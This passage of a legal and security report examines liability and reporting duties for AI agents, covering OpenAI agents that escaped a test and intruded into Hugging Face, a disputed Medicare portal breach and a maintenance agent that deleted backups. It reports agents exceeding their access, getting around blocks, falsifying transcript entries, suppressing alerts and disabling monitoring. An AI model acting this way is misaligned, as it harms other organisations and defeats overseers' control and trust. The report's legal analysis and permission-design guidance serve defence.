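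Parliament hasn't yet changed the Act to deal with any of this. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's official online text showed no changes since February 2023, when an amendment adjusted the sentencing limits in magistrates' courts. The government is working mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill instead. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would explore using the bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on October 19 to help it learn how AI security incidents happen.

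The government also plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. The consultation concerns insecure products, and none of these plans would change what a prosecutor has to prove under section 1.

### What "without right" means in Europe

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU* (2013) requires member states to criminalise certain attacks on computers. It sets a minimum, so countries can go further, and the exact offence depends on national law. The directive uses "without right" where the British Act uses "unauthorised". It defines this as conduct that the owner or another right holder of the system hasn't authorised, or that national law doesn't permit.

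Under Article 3, states must punish intentional access without right if the person gets past a security measure, at least when the case isn't minor. Article 5 covers intentionally deleting or damaging data without right and doesn't mention a security measure. An employee in case 1 who wiped other teams' backups would be outside the minimum offence in Article 3, because there was no security measure to get past, but could fall under Article 5. This result is close to the US position.

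The directive's preamble is also closer to *Van Buren* than to *Allison*. Under the preamble, breaking a user policy or terms of service shouldn't lead to criminal liability if that is the only basis for calling the access unauthorised. The same goes for disputes over an employee's private use of a work system. In case 4, breaking Amazon's terms therefore shouldn't be enough to make Perplexity criminally liable. Amazon would have to argue that its technical blocks were a security measure and that Perplexity got past them.

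In case 3, OpenAI's agents got past security measures and had no right to be in Hugging Face's systems. Intent is again the difficulty, because the preamble excludes acts committed without criminal intent, such as those of a person who "does not know that access was unauthorised".

National courts don't all define intent the same way. In German law, for example, a person can intend a result by foreseeing it as a real possibility and accepting it. A manager who thought, "The agents may well break into another company, and I can live with that", might meet this test even without wanting a break-in. A manager who knew of the risk but trusted the containment to hold would not meet it. German law could therefore treat as intentional some conduct that an American court would call reckless, but a prosecutor would need good evidence of what the manager was thinking.

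The directive builds on the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Britain, the United States and Australia have joined it. The treaty also requires conduct to be intentional and without right. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) leaves the meaning of "intentionally" to each country. Countries may also narrow the access offence, for example by requiring that the intruder got past a security measure or had a dishonest purpose.

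According to the explanatory report, anyone who runs a public website implicitly agrees to let other web users visit it, and using "bots" to retrieve information isn't in itself "without right". This supports access by an agent that reads a public product page, much as *hiQ* does in the United States. It gives less guidance on an agent that logs in to a customer's account after the site's owner has objected. The report is a guide for governments and isn't an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

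### Can an agent be "a person under its authority"?

Both European texts have a rule on poor supervision that might cover agents. Under Article 10(2) of the directive, states must be able to hold a company liable if a senior person's lack of supervision or control allowed "a person under its authority" to commit one of the listed offences for the company's benefit. Nobody has to show that the senior person wanted the offence. OpenAI's agents were certainly under-supervised, but the rule would cover their acts only if they counted as persons under the company's authority.

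The Budapest Convention rules out treating an AI system itself as the attacker. *COE Convention on Cyber Crime*, a page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reproduces Article 12, which refers to "a natural person acting under its authority", meaning a human acting under a company's authority. The convention's explanatory report mentions "an employee or an agent" of the company, but it uses "agent" in the legal sense, not to mean software.

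The directive leaves out the word "natural", so "person" could be read slightly more broadly to include a company, such as a subsidiary. But an AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person. The explanatory report says that the treaty uses technology-neutral language so that its offences will cover future technologies. That language lets the law cover a break-in carried out with new software, but it doesn't make the software a person, so it doesn't support treating an AI agent as the offender.

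Even if a court stretched "person" to include an AI agent, the rule applies only when the person under the company's authority has committed an offence. The offences require intent, so the court would have to find that the agent had criminal intent. The offence must also benefit the company, but OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on OpenAI's own test, which would have given the company false results.

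The supervision rule works better when a human uses an agent. Suppose a salesman has an agent break into a rival's database to win a contract, and a director had ignored warnings that staff were using agents this way. The salesman has committed the offence, the company stood to gain, and the director failed to supervise him. The explanatory report says that reasonable prevention can depend on the business's size, its type and its industry's standards. A company that had ignored published guidance on securing agents would find it harder to defend itself. The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative, so in some countries the company might be fined by a regulator without being convicted of a crime.

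The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime gives a prosecutor even less basis for a case than the Budapest Convention when no human meant to break in. Its access offence again requires intentional conduct without right. Article 18 requires states to make companies liable for taking part in the convention's offences, but it has no separate rule on poor supervision. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) recommends that the EU join, and EU Monitor, which tracks EU legislation, carries a description of the convention as compatible with existing EU and international instruments.

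### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia has had to consider these questions after an OpenAI agent reached public and non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, in June 2026 (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September and called it unacceptable. He said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth (*Breached!*, 2026) reports that the breach may also have affected three other government systems.

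Albanese described the access as unauthorised and said the agent had got around blocks that kept refusing its requests. Researchers soon questioned this account. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived copies of the site's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may have gone where the site sent it. Ciaran Martin, the former British cyber security chief, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", without saying what they were, and neither side had released the agent's logs.

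The disagreement matters under Australia's Criminal Code because its basic access offence, section 478.1, covers only "restricted data", meaning data protected by an access control system. If the portal sent visitors to an open address, the files may not have been restricted, even if the government had never meant to publish them. If the agent got around a working block, the files probably were restricted. It should be possible to tell from the logs which account is right.

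Even then, the offence requires a person who intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so a prosecutor might be able to link the access to whoever launched the agent. Proving what that person intended and knew would be as hard as it is elsewhere. For human insiders, the Code is closer to *Van Buren*, since an ulterior purpose alone doesn't make access unauthorised.

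Australia's rules on companies are unusual, and they come closest to solving the problem of intent. A court can attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that authorised or permitted an offence. A prosecutor can prove permission by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance, so the prosecutor doesn't always have to find one guilty manager. However, a few ignored alerts might show poor containment without showing a culture that tolerated hacking. The conduct must also still amount to an offence, and courts usually attribute conduct to a company through an employee, officer or human agent.

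When the doubts emerged in September, the government responded with a task force, a parliamentary inquiry and a possible referral to the Australian Federal Police. A referral would have been only a request to investigate, not a finding that anybody had committed a crime.

The table compares the main rules. "Misuse of granted access" means that a human insider uses access they already have in a way the system's owner has forbidden.

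| Law | Must the actor be a person? | Does misuse of granted access count? | Is recklessness enough? | Can a company be liable for poor supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CFAA | Yes | Usually not as unauthorised access; intentional, unauthorised damage does | Only for damage, after intentional unauthorised access | Not for poor supervision alone |
| UK: Computer Misuse Act | Yes | Yes, if the employer set clear limits and the employee knew of them | Only for damage, and the person must know that the act is unauthorised | The Act has no such rule |
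| EU: Directive 2013/40 | Yes | Not if it only breaks a policy or terms of service; deleting data without right can | No, though some countries define intent broadly | Yes, if a person under its authority commits an offence for its benefit |
| Budapest Convention | Yes | Depends on national law | No, but each country defines intent | Yes, if a human under its authority commits an offence for its benefit |
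| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Yes | Depends on national law | No | No separate rule |
| Australia: Criminal Code | Yes | Not merely because of an ulterior purpose | Only for damage, and the person must know that the act is unauthorised | Partly, if its culture tolerated the offence or failed to require compliance |

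## Working out who can be sued and what must be reported

Criminal law is often hard to apply to what an AI agent does because nobody wanted the agent to do it. Civil law can usually avoid this problem. If a boiler explodes and wrecks the house next door, the neighbour can sue the owner for failing to maintain it, without proving that anyone intended the damage. Many reporting rules apply once data is gone or a service has stopped, whatever the cause, so regulators often don't have to show fault either.

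### Negligence

Negligence is the most likely basis for a claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI, sets out the state's general rule that people must answer for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". A claimant has to prove four things:

1. *Duty.* The defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
2. *Breach.* The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have.
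3. *Causation.* The harm wouldn't have happened otherwise, and it was a foreseeable kind of result.
4. *Damage.* The claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.

A company answers for its employees' carelessness at work, so the claimant doesn't have to find anyone with criminal intent.

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July intrusion (case 3). Duty should be fairly easy to show, since people who create a danger generally owe care to those it threatens, including strangers. For breach, US judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, $B$, is less than the probability of harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$:

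$$B < P \times L.$$

If isolating a test properly costs $100,000 and skipping the isolation creates a 5% chance of a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $500,000, so the company should have paid for it. Nobody has reliable figures for the July test, but the June alert should have raised anyone's estimate of $P$, the probability of a loss.

The alert and the decision to run the test without the usual safeguards also made the harm easier to foresee. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face*, an article by the law firm Vorys, warns that relaxed safeguards may increase a company's exposure by showing that it knew about the risks. OpenAI could answer that it had tried to contain the agents and that nobody expected hundreds of them to cooperate. But courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events,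 and OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers.

OpenAI would also struggle to argue that the agents' own choices broke the chain of causation. An independent person's crime sometimes breaks it, but an AI agent isn't a person, and a defendant is still liable if the intervening act is the very risk the defendant should have guarded against.

Damage could be the weakest part of the claim. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace credentials, and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. These losses are mostly financial. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost trade when a gas leak drove local residents away, because negligence law generally doesn't compensate strangers for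 purely financial loss. Hugging Face would have to show that the intrusion damaged its property or that an exception applied.

In case 1, the company that ran the maintenance agent is also the victim, so it can't sue itself. It could sue the agent's supplier, but their contract probably limits what it can recover, and its own carelessness would count against it. If a court put the loss at $500,000 and found the company 70% at fault for giving the agent access to all 40 repositories, the supplier would owe at most $150,000.

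A client whose files were in the deleted backups would have a better claim, which would be against the company. OWASP's list of risks already describes agents that delete backups to save money, so the company could hardly argue that the deletion was unforeseeable. The client's contract with the company may again matter more than negligence law, especially if the company had promised to keep the backups.

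### Product liability

Product liability lets an injured person recover from the maker or seller of a defective product without proving carelessness in the ordinary sense. The defect may be in how the maker built a particular item, in the design, or in missing warnings. A claimant could argue that an agent able to delete backups without asking anyone has a defective design, particularly if a confirmation step would have cost little to add.

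US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. Product liability is also harder to apply in Case 3 because it usually concerns something a company has sold or supplied. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released", but the agents that entered Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and no one had bought them.

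In case 1 the company did acquire a product, but the limit on financial losses applies again. Product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to other property, so buyers who are merely disappointed with a product have to rely on their contracts. The company would have to persuade a court that the backups the agent destroyed were property separate from the product.

The European Union's new product liability directive settles part of this by treating software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and covers the destruction or corruption of data only for individuals who don't use that data professionally. Someone whose agent wiped their family photographs could therefore claim if the agent was defective, but the company with the missing backups could not.

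### Would courts impose strict liability?

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. US courts already apply this rule to people who keep wild animals, so comparing an AI developer to a tiger's owner appeals to claimants.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he says claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. This is harder while the industry is still working out what counts as reasonable safety practice. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

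Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI companies, is more optimistic about existing law. He told Axios that consumer protection and product liability law can cover much of what is needed while Washington is deadlocked, with firms like his acting almost as "private attorneys general". He has a financial interest in that view, but Calo partly agrees with him. Clarkson needs some claims to succeed under existing law, and Calo thinks they can if claimants prove carelessness.

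Fault may also be easier to prove than the complexity of the models suggests. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. A court might similarly infer fault when an agent is found inside another company's servers, since a well-contained agent shouldn't be there. The inference is weaker in case 1, where a deleted backup could have several innocent explanations.

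Some claimants are pleading both theories. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The 10 counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable. The suit concerns conversations with a chatbot, not break-ins by agents, but a ruling on strict liability would matter for both kinds of case.

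### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, and US courts have extended it to computers. It seems to fit case 3, except that two of its requirements are awkward to apply.

A trespass claim in California requires harm to the computer itself. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent six rounds of critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. Intel spent time trying to block them, but California's Supreme Court held that this wasn't trespass because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. Hugging Face has a stronger case than Intel because the agents ran their own code on its machines. It would still need evidence that the code impaired the machines, and the cost of investigating wouldn't be enough by itself.

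Trespass also requires the defendant to have intended the contact, though not the harm, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended any contact with Hugging Face. A trespass claim therefore faces much of the same difficulty as a prosecution. It would be stronger against a company that discovered where its agents were and let them continue.

In case 1, the company owns both the agent and the backups, so there is no trespass. Even if some of the backups belonged to a client, the engineer didn't mean the agent to touch them.

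### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They can't defend against any of these claims by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Air Canada made the best-known attempt at this argument. Its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight, and the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it, so AB 316 probably changes few outcomes and mostly saves claimants from having to contest the argument.

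The law firm Baker Botts calls the bar "narrow but targeted", and a claimant must still prove every element of the claim. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to preserve other defences, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). A defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations.

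For the maintenance agent, its supplier could still argue that:

- a clean-up job with the wrong date deleted the backups, and the agent didn't;
- no reasonable supplier would have expected the agent to delete them;
- the company was at fault for giving the agent access to all 40 repositories.

AB 316 forbids defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because the agent chose to do it. They can still make the second argument, that they couldn't have known it would make that choice. The two arguments are similar and may rest on the same transcripts, so judges will have to distinguish them. The second also gets weaker with every published incident, since each one makes the next easier to foresee.

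The bill still allows evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity", a phrase that almost certainly excludes the AI system. A jury could divide the blame between the supplier, operator and victim, but it couldn't assign, say, 40% to the AI agent and leave that share of the damages unpaid.

AB 316 covers anyone who "used" the AI, so its bar applies to customers as well as companies. If Andrew's gym had been in California, he couldn't have defended himself by saying that his assistant removed the stranger on its own initiative. He could still have argued that nobody booking a gym class would expect an assistant to do that. AB 316 applies only to civil cases, so a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

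### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business arm in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, traditionally in cases such as polluted rivers and blocked roads.

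The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and describes the intrusion as "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with flaws they could exploit. On this theory, OpenAI did wrong in how it ran its tests, so it doesn't matter whether the agents count as attackers.

California also accuses OpenAI of deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but according to the complaint, it broke its own policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

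The deception claim looks safer than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. Nuisance is harder to argue, since Hugging Face is a private company rather than a public resource like a river. But California's courts have widened the doctrine before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes.

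The state wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, repayment of money that it improperly obtained, and surrender of any resulting profits. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be

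$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000,$$

which OpenAI would barely notice. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, and a million misled users would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for each defendant. The orders could matter more than either figure, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Common practice in an industry can be evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't excuse a company if the whole industry is careless, and it isn't a defense to a claim of deception. In early December,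 three weeks into the case, no ruling on its merits had been reported.

Private groups are using the same law. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the company "straightforwardly violated California law". Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The complaint alleges, among other incidents, that an agent sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. Unlike the attorney general, private claimants under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves, so the nonprofits may lose before a court considers the agents' conduct.

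### What triggers a duty to report

Lawsuits take years, but an organisation may have to report an incident within a day. Reporting rules differ on whether it must first establish that somebody lacked authority.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach mostly by what happened to the data. The term covers a breach of security that leads to "accidental or unlawful" destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. This doesn't require an intruder, and European regulators' guidance gives accidental deletion as an example. An organisation that controls the data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

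NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services such as energy, health and cloud computing, is wider because it isn't limited to personal data. It defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Organisations must report significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The early warning must mention any suspicion of an unlawful or malicious act, but an incident doesn't have to be malicious to be reportable. More detailed EU rules for cloud providers and some other digital firms list suspected malicious access as one of several reporting triggers, which also include large financial losses.

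US federal law has no single definition of an incident. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 covers events that jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority". Once CISA's implementing rule takes effect, the Act will require covered organisations to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The definition for federal agencies' own systems uses the same phrase but also includes violations of security or acceptable use policies, which an AI agent could commit without exceeding its permissions.

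Listed companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence". When it adopted the rule in 2023, the SEC explained that it generally regards an accident as unauthorized, even with no sign of malice.

Banking regulators' rule covers any occurrence that actually harms a system or its data, whether or not anyone acted without authority. Banks must report such an occurrence within 36 hours of determining that it has materially disrupted their business or is reasonably likely to do so. The regulators gave a failed software upgrade as an example.

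Most of these duties fall on the organisation that lost the data or the service. In case 3 that is Hugging Face, and possibly the customers whose datasets the agents accessed, if the datasets contained personal data. The company whose agents broke in may have nothing to report under these rules unless its own systems or data were also affected.

### How SB 53 describes a model's conduct

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) puts the duty on developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

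A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
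- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item describes an AI system as the source of an attack more directly than any of the criminal statutes. It doesn't make the system an offender, because every duty in SB 53 falls on the developer, which the law defines as a person. The imaginary human serves only to measure how serious the conduct is.

SB 53's comparison to a human resembles Paul Ohm's exercise of reading "OpenAI employee" in place of "AI agent". The intent can be imaginary because SB 53 doesn't require a conviction, but applying the comparison still involves some guesswork. Whether a killing is murder depends on the killer's state of mind, and SB 53 doesn't specify what the hypothetical human was thinking. Cyberattacks avoid this problem because SB 53 lists them separately, without the comparison. But it doesn't define "cyberattack", so the old argument about whether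 an attack requires malice could return.

The reporting duty is narrower than the definition of risk. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and two of those three require death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face intrusion was a cyberattack without meaningful supervision, but its known effects were far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

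The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Deception doesn't count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its July test to elicit hacking, not the falsified transcript entries that METR found, so the reporting duty arguably applied. A possibly stronger example is OpenAI's October disclosure, reported by Boone, that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The public may never learn whether OpenAI reported either one under SB 53, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

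A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

### What the company with the missing backups should do

The company discovers at nine on Tuesday morning that the maintenance agent has deleted several repositories' backups. It should work through the reporting rules in this order:

1. Record which data and services the deletion affected, leaving the cause for later.
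2. Find out whose data it was and whether any of it was personal.
3. List the rules and contracts that apply to the company.
4. Work out when each deadline started.
5. Judge whether the effects are serious enough under each rule.
6. Ask whether the agent lacked authority, but only for rules that depend on it.
7. Report what is known and correct it later if necessary.

Suppose one backup held customer records and the company operates in the EU. If the live database is intact, customers have probably lost nothing, so the company can record the breach without notifying the regulator. If the live copy is corrupt, customers may have lost records they need, and the company probably has to notify. If it became aware of the breach at nine on Tuesday, it has until nine on Friday to do so. If it also provides a service that NIS2 covers and the loss is significant, the early warning is due by nine on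 Wednesday. The company could easily need longer than that to find out whether somebody planted an instruction for the agent.

| Rule | Must someone have lacked authority? | First deadline | Does the deletion count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No, accidental loss is enough | 72 hours after becoming aware | Yes, if it destroyed personal data; the company notifies unless a risk to people is unlikely |
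| NIS2 | No, under the general test | 24 hours after becoming aware | Yes, but reportable only if significant |
| US critical infrastructure act | Yes | 72 hours after reasonably believing that it occurred, once the rule is in force | Arguable, and only if substantial |
| SEC rule | Yes, but accidents generally qualify | Four business days after finding it material | Only if material |
| US banking rule | No | 36 hours after determining that it is reportable | Only if it materially disrupts a bank |
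| SB 53 | Not for deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery | No |

The most likely mistake is to stop at the first step because "nobody broke in". The log shows a valid account using a permission that an administrator had granted, so the technical team records the deletion as a fault and doesn't tell the lawyers. But reporting duties under the GDPR and NIS2 don't depend on whether anyone broke in. Failing to notify a breach can bring a GDPR fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

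The reasoning is unreliable even where authority does matter. The account had permission to delete the backups, but nobody had decided to let the agent delete them. A lawyer might still conclude that the deletion wasn't "without lawful authority", since the data and the agent both belonged to the company. That conclusion would depend on who owned the data and what the company had authorised, and the storage log doesn't record either.

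## Writing permissions and threat models that cover the agent

The company with the missing backups struggled to decide whether the deletion was authorised because nobody had written down what the maintenance agent was for. An administrator had opened 40 repositories to it, an engineer had asked for one update, and no document connected the two. An operator can avoid most of this trouble by taking six steps before an agent starts work:

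1. Give the agent its own identity.
2. Record who delegated authority to it, and for what.
3. Limit its permissions to the task.
4. Write down the task's purpose and the effects the agent must not cause.
5. Log its actions where it can't alter the log.
6. Name the people who may revoke its access.

Identity comes first because the other five steps have to refer to a named agent. The agent needs its own account and a credential that is hard for anyone else to use. In its August post on agents' credentials, NIST warns that an ordinary access token works for whoever holds it. Some newer tokens also require the holder to prove possession of a secret key. An agent that picks up stray credentials, as OpenAI's did in July, couldn't use one of these tokens without also finding the key.

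The delegation record can be short. For the maintenance agent, it might state that a named engineer asked it to update the billing repository and nothing else, and that the request expires at six o'clock. The storage system should write the log itself and send it to a machine that the agent can't reach. Each entry should include the delegation, the account and the command. Without the delegation, an agent with too much access can approve payments or alter contracts and still look legitimate in the log. Enterprise Security Tech describes this risk in its report on government guidance for agents.

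Revoking an agent's access has to be fast. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that companies as different as Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare asked for much the same things, including revocation at machine speed. Software can suspend an account within seconds of an alert, but someone still has to decide whether to restore it. That person needs the authority to keep an agent switched off even when a deadline is close. They also need a list of every credential the agent has created or copied, because those credentials still work after its main account is disabled.

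### How a computer decides whether to allow an action

When an agent tries to do something, the access control system considers three things. The subject is the account that makes the request, the object is what it wants to act on, and the action is what it wants to do. The maintenance agent's request might be:

$$(\text{maintenance agent},\ \text{payroll backup},\ \text{delete}).$$

The system compares this with its rules and returns yes or no. More complex systems also use facts such as the time of day or how sensitive a file is.

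The agent's purpose isn't among these facts. An agent sends the same request to delete a backup whether the company no longer needs the backup or the agent is making room for something else. The system could require a reason, but the agent would supply it, and a misaligned agent could give a false one.

The operator can partly solve this problem by translating the purpose into objects and actions. No access control system can check "Update the billing software", so the operator could write the rule as "Write to the billing repository, and delete no backups", which is checkable. The translation loses some of what the engineer meant, so the operator should also keep the original purpose on file. Investigators will want it if the agent does something that the rules allowed but nobody expected.

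### Acting with somebody else's authority

An agent usually works for someone, so the system needs a rule for whose permissions apply. If the system checks only the agent's permissions, the agent can become a confused deputy, like the patching agent that deleted firewall logs for a malicious employee.

The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user without permission to write to the billing file asked the compiler to save debugging output there. The compiler used its own permission and overwrote the billing records, because it had no way to track whose authority it was using for which file.

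AI agents are especially prone to this because they take instructions in ordinary language from many people. Suppose a contractor who can read and write to one repository asks the maintenance agent to copy code from another. If the storage system checks only the agent's account, the contractor gets the code. The usual remedy is to attach both identities to the request and allow only what both may do. If $P_A$ is the set of actions permitted to the agent, $P_U$ the set permitted to the user and $T$ the set covered by the task, the system should allow only

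$$P_A \cap P_U \cap T.$$

The same rule applies when one agent passes work to another, so authority can shrink at each handover but never grow. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry this information along the whole chain.

$T$ matters most in the maintenance case because the engineer may well have had permission to delete backups, in which case checking both identities would have changed nothing. The rule also can't detect a prompt injection. If an outsider's note redirects the agent, the request still carries the names of a real agent and a real engineer, and only the task limit can block it.

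### What NIST has worked out so far

In NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. They also asked how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to tie its actions to a human's approval. Most of the standards they listed already exist, such as OAuth, which lets a user give software limited access to an account without handing over the password.

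The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and a second post on agents' identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The demonstration project was still being planned in November. NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis.

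The project will start with agents that companies run on their own systems. Booth and colleagues left out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. This scope suits the maintenance agent but gives little help to Amazon, which has to deal with a customer's agent, or to Hugging Face, which had no warning that agents were coming.

### Counting the gap

The maintenance case shows how much a task limit can achieve. Suppose the storage system recognises three actions for each repository: reading it, writing to it and deleting its backups. With all 40 repositories open, the agent has

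$$40 \times 3 = 120$$

permitted actions. The billing software uses code from two shared libraries, each in its own repository. To update it, the agent has to read all three repositories and write to one, which makes four actions. The permission-intent gap is therefore $120 - 4 = 116$ actions. It consists of 40 backup deletions, 39 writes to other repositories and 37 reads.

An administrator could instead grant read and write access to those three repositories only. That permits six actions and leaves a gap of two, both writes to the shared libraries. Removing those two would be better, but many systems bundle reading and writing into one role, and separating them takes extra work.

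The count is a crude measure because it gives every action equal weight. Writing to a library that all the company's products depend on could do far more damage than reading 37 repositories. An administrator who only has time to close part of a gap should start with the actions that would be hardest to undo.

With the smaller grant, the system would have refused to delete the backups. The update might then have missed its deadline, and administrators grant too much access to avoid such delays. The agent might also have looked for another way to free up space. But an agent that tries to get around a refusal leaves failed requests in the log, which moves it from case 1 towards case 2, where conventional security tools work much better. Under the original settings, the deletion produced no warning sign until the next morning.

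### Harm inside the four actions

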